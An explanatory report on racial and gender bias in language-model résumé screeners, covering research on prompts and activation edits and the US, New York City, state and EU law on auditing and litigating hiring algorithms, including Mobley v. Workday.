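Karvonen and Marks added membership in a college's alumni technology network, a cue that employers rarely delete, to anonymous résumés. They used two historically Black colleges, Howard University and Morehouse College, and two mostly white ones, Georgetown University and Emory University. They chose Howard and Georgetown because both are in Washington, and Morehouse and Emory because both are in Atlanta.

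When the prompt included Meta's details, all four open-weight models favoured applicants from the Black colleges, by an average of 2.3 to 7.6 percentage points. Deleting names would not have prevented this. The colleges may also differ in prestige or academic focus, as Karvonen and Marks acknowledge, so the gap alone does not show that the models were responding to race.

### Telling a model not to discriminate

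An employer could leave the cues in place and tell the model to ignore them. Karvonen and Marks compared four such instructions:

- a reminder that discrimination is illegal
- a warning that demographic characteristics must not influence the decision in either direction
- a request to check for hidden assumptions and unnecessary requirements
- a long statement of the principles of equal opportunity

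Earlier studies had found that such instructions nearly eliminated bias in simple tests. With Meta's details in the prompt, the results were inconsistent, and each of the four instructions produced the smallest racial gap for at least one of the seven models. For Mistral Small, the warning against bias in either direction left a gap of 4 points between names, while the other three instructions left gaps of 13 to 15 points. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the same warning left a gap of 11 points, twice the gap left by the request to check for hidden assumptions. Because every prompt contained an instruction, the experiment cannot show how much larger the gaps would have been without one.

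Asking a model to explain its decision is no more dependable. When Tan's team required a short explanation before each answer, the average gap between groups rose to 7.2 points in both formats. Some models improved and others got worse, and the overall change could easily be due to chance.

### Editing the model's internal representation

Karvonen and Marks also tried to change what the model does with the cue internally. As a model processes text, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers called activations. These numbers can be treated as a position in a space with thousands of dimensions. If texts about Black and white people tend to occupy different positions, the line between the two averages gives a direction that corresponds roughly to race. The edit removes differences along that direction in four steps:

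1. Run the model on short invented scenarios about Black and white people, and calculate the average activations for each group at every layer, $r_B$ and $r_W$.
2. Subtract one average from the other, divide each number by its standard deviation so that the most variable ones do not dominate, and scale the result to length 1. This gives the direction $u$.
3. Find where each group's average lies along that direction, and take the midpoint:

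$$b=\frac{1}{2}\left(\langle r_B,u\rangle+\langle r_W,u\rangle\right)$$

4. When the model reads a real application, move its activations $v$ to the midpoint along that direction:

$$v'=v-\left(\langle v,u\rangle-b\right)u$$

Here $\langle v,u\rangle$ is the position of $v$ along the direction $u$. Suppose the two averages lie at 2 and 6, so the midpoint is 4. An application at 2.5 and another at 5 would both move to 4. The parts of $v$ at right angles to $u$, which may include the applicant's experience, would stay the same. The researchers found a direction for gender in the same way and applied both edits to every token at every layer.

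The table shows the results with Meta's details in the prompt, averaged over the four instructions. Positive gaps favour Black names or colleges. The last column shows the change on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge.

| Model | College gap before edit | College gap after edit | Name gap after edit | Change in MMLU score, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 7.6 | −1.0 | −0.6 | −0.1 |
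| Gemma-3 12B | 7.6 | −2.1 | 0.2 | −3.7 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 2.6 | 1.0 | 0.5 | −1.1 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 2.3 | 0.3 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The edit reduced the gaps far more consistently than any instruction did. It also worked on colleges, although the researchers derived it from unrelated scenarios, which suggests that the models' preference for Howard and Morehouse involved race. However, it overcorrected Gemma-3 12B, which ended up favouring the white colleges by 2.1 points on average and by 4.5 points under one instruction.

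The edit also changed how many applicants the models selected. Before the edit, Gemma-3 12B selected 48% of applications with white names and 59% of those with Black names. Afterwards, it selected 67% of both. Mistral Small's rate for Black names fell from 46% to 33%, which matched its rate for white names. With the plain prompt, where there was little bias to remove, no model's overall selection rate changed by more than 1.8 percentage points.

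An employer that uses a model only through a vendor's interface cannot make this edit, because it requires access to the model's activations. The method also depends on how the model represents race. Setting the position to zero instead of the midpoint left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. Moving activations along one direction cannot remove information about race that the model stores in other ways. Karvonen and Marks tested the method only for Black and white applicants and for men and women.

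### Auditing applications without names

Once an employer deletes names, a name-swap experiment reveals almost nothing about the screener, because both versions of an application become identical. A gap of zero shows only that the deletion worked, which is still worth checking because a name can remain in an email address, a file name or a reference letter.

After names are removed, an auditor can still swap other cues, such as colleges, but has to know which ones to look for. Comparing the selection rates of real applicants can reveal a disparity from any source, but the auditor needs to know each applicant's group. Software that infers race from names is often wrong, and the names may have been deleted. An employer that deletes names should therefore ask applicants for their race and sex separately, store the answers under an applicant number, and hide them from the screening tool and the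 recruiters.

The French researchers could measure the 13-point gap because they collected applicants' details from administrative records and telephone surveys. A firm that received only the anonymous résumés would have learned the backgrounds of the people it interviewed, but not of those it rejected.

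## How courts and regulators use the definitions

US law has two theories of employment discrimination, and each matches one way of auditing a hiring tool. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected trait, which is what a name-swap experiment tests. Disparate impact means using a neutral practice that disadvantages a group without adequate justification, and the first evidence of it is a difference in selection rates between groups. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers both for race, color, religion, sex and national origin. Other laws cover age and disability.

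In disparate-treatment cases, courts usually ask whether the employer would have decided differently if the person had not had the protected trait. Kline and Walters note that the law treats an employer who dislikes Black applicants the same as one who uses race to predict productivity. Researchers worry that names also signal class, but Kline and Walters expect courts to see it as a pretext if an employer claims that a name mattered only as a sign of family background.

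No legal theory is based specifically on equal error rates or calibration. These measures matter mainly when an employer defends a practice that has a disparate impact, because the employer must then show how the practice relates to the job.

### The three stages of an impact case

The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). A power company required a high school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Neither requirement was significantly related to doing the job well, and both excluded Black workers disproportionately. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court held that the company could still be liable. Congress amended Title VII in 1991 to set out how such a case proceeds:

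1. The claimant shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

Watkins and colleagues argue that an impact ratio below 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a court to find disparate impact. A court can still find it when the gap is smaller but statistically significant, and an employer may be able to justify a larger gap. Watkins and colleagues conclude that the ratio is irrelevant to a court's finding. That slightly overstates the point, because a significance test uses the same selection rates and the ratio helps describe the size of the gap.

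Courts also have to decide which people to compare. Watkins and colleagues give the example of a claimant who could compare women firefighters in Brooklyn with the population of either Brooklyn or all of New York City. Some claims have failed because the comparison group was too broad. Hiring software records who applied, which makes it easier to choose a comparison group, but the court must still decide whether to analyze different jobs together. Standard significance tests also sometimes give different results on the same data.

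The claimant must then connect the gap to a practice. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), the Supreme Court rejected a claim against an Alaskan salmon cannery that rested on the difference in racial composition between its cannery jobs and its other jobs. With a screening tool, the claimant may have to separate the tool's effect from the effects of the employer's settings and the recruiters' choices. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 lets a claimant challenge the whole process if its parts cannot be separated for analysis.

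The third stage could become more important with software, because a vendor can produce and compare many versions of a tool. Suppose dropping one game from a hiring test raised the impact ratio from 0.70 to 0.85 without making the test less accurate. A claimant could present the shorter test as the alternative, but would probably need the vendor's data to find it.

### Federal policy in late 2026

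On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department narrowed its interpretation of all three stages. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) argues that the law can penalise unequal results only when they point to a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. It rejects the approach of the Uniform Guidelines, the source of the four-fifths rule:

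| Stage | Uniform Guidelines | Office of Legal Counsel |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical showing | If the whole process has an adverse impact, the employer examines its parts | The claimant proves which practice caused the gap |
| Justification | The employer normally validates the procedure | Tests and similar requirements are presumed job-related unless irrational or arbitrary |
| Alternative | The employer should prefer a procedure that is about equally valid and has less impact | The claimant proves that an alternative works just as well, taking cost into account |

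The opinion mainly argues that employers who fear liability will choose people by race to make their numbers look better. It also objects to the burden of validation, counting 34 "essential" documentation requirements for a study that links test scores to job performance.

Former agency leaders dispute this reading, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*. They argue that the Supreme Court has long treated the two theories as compatible, and that the opinion relies heavily on a concurrence by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined. The presumption in favour of employers is also hard to reconcile with the 1991 law, which requires the employer to demonstrate that its practice is job-related.

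The opinion guides federal agencies but does not bind courts, and several agencies have acted on it or on related policy:

- OPM, the federal government's personnel office, removed references to the guidelines from its hiring regulations. NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations* gives July 31 as the effective date and adds that federal agencies must still use job-related selection procedures.
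- The Labor Department rescinded its regulations under a 1965 order on federal contractors, which President Trump had revoked in January 2025, as its final rule in the Federal Register (2026) explains. HR Daily Advisor reports that this took effect on October 26 and removed the guidelines from the contractor rules. It calls these the only regulations that contained the guidelines, but the EEOC has its own version.
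- The EEOC plans to rescind that version. Its regulatory agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, according to National Law Review. By October, the proposal had gone to the White House for review, as Law360 reported.

Rescinding the guidelines would remove the agencies' benchmark but not the right to sue. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) makes this point when it advises employers to keep monitoring their selection rates. The guidelines were never binding in the way a statute is. The EEOC notes in its *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* (2026) that Title VII lets it issue legislative regulations only on procedure, recordkeeping and reporting.

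The same statement announces a plan to end the annual reports in which employers with at least 100 workers give the demographic make-up of their workforce. These reports don't count applicants, so nobody can calculate selection rates from them, but without them regulators would lose one way to identify employers to examine.

### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 requires some employers to calculate impact ratios even if no one has complained. Employers and employment agencies that use an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs in the city must have an independent auditor test the tool no more than a year before they use it. They must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, gives the maximum penalty as $1,500 per violation per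 day.

The auditor compares groups by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The law does not require tests for age or disability. The auditor calculates impact ratios from selection rates if the tool selects candidates, or from "scoring rates" if it scores them. A group's scoring rate is the share of its members who score above the median for the whole sample.

Critics object that the median can understate bias when an employer advances only the top few candidates. Suppose two equally large groups have bell-shaped scores whose averages are 0.2 standard deviations apart. About 54% of one group and 46% of the other score above the median, for a ratio of 0.85. If the employer advances only the top 10% of all candidates, the ratio is 0.70. The audit also counts a score just above the median the same as a perfect one, so two groups could have identical scoring rates even if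 one group got all the highest scores. The criticism may not apply to an employer that rejects only the weakest candidates, because its actual ratio may be higher than the audit's.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.50 and keep using the tool, although the published figure might encourage a lawsuit under other laws. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer that treats the score as one factor among several may decide that it doesn't need an audit.

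In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city enforced the law. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The city relied largely on complaints, but when the auditors placed test calls about hiring tools to its 311 hotline, three quarters did not reach the right department. A low number of complaints is therefore weak evidence that employers comply, especially since applicants may not know that an employer used a tool.

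### Mobley v. Workday

The best-known American case about hiring software is against a vendor, Workday. Derek Mobley sued the company in 2023, alleging that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled, according to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026). Courts have so far ruled on which claims can proceed and who can join them, but not on whether the software discriminated against anyone.

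Workday does not employ the applicants, so Mobley first had to show that the law could apply to the company. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in Northern California allowed the case to continue on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. On May 16, 2025, she preliminarily certified a collective action for age discrimination, which let other applicants receive notice and join. More than 15,000 have joined.

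In June 2026, she also refused to dismiss claims under California law. Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reports that Workday's headquarters in the state gave those claims a sufficient basis. Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, describes the ruling more broadly as a refusal to dismiss the discrimination claims against Workday. The ruling let those claims continue but did not find that they were true.

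The plaintiffs now want to represent nationwide classes of applicants who allege discrimination by race, sex, age or disability. On November 10, 2026, Workday opposed that request and asked the court to break up the age collective. Bot Mutiny summarises its arguments:

- The three disputed features came from two different companies and used different training data, and the employers decided whom to reject.
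- For most of the people who joined the age collective, there is no evidence that Workday's AI features scored, sorted, ranked or screened them.
- The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data from the case did not include it, and declined to give an opinion on causation.
- The plaintiffs described the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

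These are one party's arguments. The last argument is weak evidence that the features had no effect, since most applicants for most jobs are rejected or hear nothing, with or without AI. But it shows why lists of rejections cannot establish what the software did. To establish that, the plaintiffs would need to compare selection rates by age among applicants the software had scored.

In such a dispute, applicants could use records like those from pymetrics to show adverse impact that the pooled figures hid. The vendor could use the same records to argue that the impact varied too much between positions to prove one claim for all applicants.

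Judge Lin is due to hear both motions on March 9, 2027. If she breaks up the collective, its members would have to pursue their age claims individually. The Justice Department's opinion should have little direct effect on those claims, because it expressly excludes age discrimination and this is a private lawsuit. Workday could still cite the opinion's reasoning against the race and sex claims.

### State and European rules

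Some states have their own rules on AI in employment. Since January 1, 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against protected groups in recruitment, hiring and other employment decisions. Employers must also give notice when they use AI for these purposes, and may not use postcodes as a proxy for a protected group. The postcode rule would apply to a screener that uses postcodes to penalise applicants from poorer neighbourhoods, even if it has no access to their names.

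Connecticut's SB 5 took effect on October 1, 2026. Mills reports that employers there cannot defend against a discrimination claim by saying that AI made the decision. Neither state's rule requires a particular impact ratio.

The European Union's AI Act classifies systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk. Providers must manage risks, examine training data for possible bias, keep technical records and design the systems so that people can oversee them. Employers must monitor the systems they use and tell candidates about them. The Act does not require equal selection rates or equal error rates, so providers must choose measures of bias that suit the system and justify their choice.

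The Act originally set August 2, 2026, as the start date for these duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them for recruitment systems until December 2, 2027, at the latest. Existing European laws against direct and indirect discrimination, which roughly correspond to disparate treatment and disparate impact, apply regardless of the start date.

### What a name swap proves about one employer

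A published audit can show that employers or models discriminate on average, but a court usually wants to know what happened to a particular person. Kline and Walters take the position of a regulator, who asks whether an employer would systematically treat applicants differently by race. An employer that would do so may still not have rejected any of an auditor's applicants because of race, for example if none of them was strong enough to be called back under any name.

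Kline and Walters applied their method to a later experiment that sent applications from two white and two Black applicants to each job opening for recent college graduates. They estimate that at least 85% of the employers that called both white applicants and neither Black one were discriminating. But their more detailed statistical model of the same experiment puts the figure at only 62%, rising to 80% if the Black applicants were better qualified. The strength of the evidence depends heavily on the model, and even 85% would leave a 15% chance that an accused employer was innocent.

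Sending more applications to each job makes false accusations rarer, but most discriminating employers still go undetected. In the preferred model, 17% of employers discriminate by race. With ten applications per job, a regulator could identify 7% of the discriminating employers while wrongly accusing fewer than 0.2% of the others. Among 1,000 employers, that means about 12 correct accusations, at most 2 false ones, and about 158 discriminating employers missed. Choosing the applications more carefully would raise the detection rate to about 10%. If the regulator instead accused every employer whose result had a p-value below 0.01, most of the accusations would be wrong.

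An auditor with access to an employer's software can gather much stronger evidence by submitting a claimant's own application many times under different names, using the employer's prompt and settings from the time of the decision. If the application advances in 90% of runs under one set of names and 60% under another, the software probably contributed to the difference in the claimant's chances. This comes close to the question a court asks about an individual, although a recruiter may have made the final decision for other reasons.

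A published test of the underlying model is much less useful in court, because the employer may have used a different version, removed names or added instructions. The law is also less settled on whether a model's response to a name counts as disparate treatment by an employer who did not know about it. Kline and Walters's analysis concerns employers who make the decisions themselves.

### Preferences for minority candidates

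Most recent language models that respond to names slightly favour Black or female candidates. This preference can also be disparate treatment under Title VII. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court held that courts cannot require more evidence from members of a majority group than from anyone else. A white man who could show that an employer's software rejected him because of his race or sex would have the same kind of claim as a Black woman who could show that it rejected her because of hers.

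Some legal scholars have argued that white and male claimants cannot bring disparate-impact cases. The Office of Legal Counsel rejects this view, citing language in *Griggs* that protects both minority and majority groups. *Ames* concerned disparate treatment and did not settle the question.

In *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979) and *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987), the Supreme Court allowed employers to adopt voluntary affirmative action plans in limited circumstances. The EEOC voted to rescind its guidelines on such plans on June 30, 2026, but this did not overturn the two decisions (J. J. Keller, *EEOC rescinds guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans*, 2026). The decisions would probably not help an employer whose model has an unplanned preference, because the employer never adopted a plan with a purpose and limits.

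Correcting a disparate impact can also create a disparate-treatment claim. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done better. The Supreme Court ruled against the city because it lacked a "strong basis in evidence" that using the results would make it liable for disparate impact. The 1991 law also prohibits employers from adjusting test scores or using different cut-offs by race or sex. This ban would rule out the separate cut-offs that Hardt and colleagues proposed to achieve equalized odds.

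The law is less certain for vendors that try to remove group differences before anyone applies. The *Ricci* majority said that an employer may consider how to design a fair test for all groups before giving it. On that view, a vendor could choose whichever of two equally accurate models produces smaller group differences. The Office of Legal Counsel is stricter and treats even a neutral change as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. A vendor that trains its models to meet the four-fifths rule could face that accusation, even though every applicant gets the same test and cut-off. Deleting names is easier to defend because it is not designed to favour any group, and the Office's opinion lists blind auditions among the procedures it presumes to be job-related.
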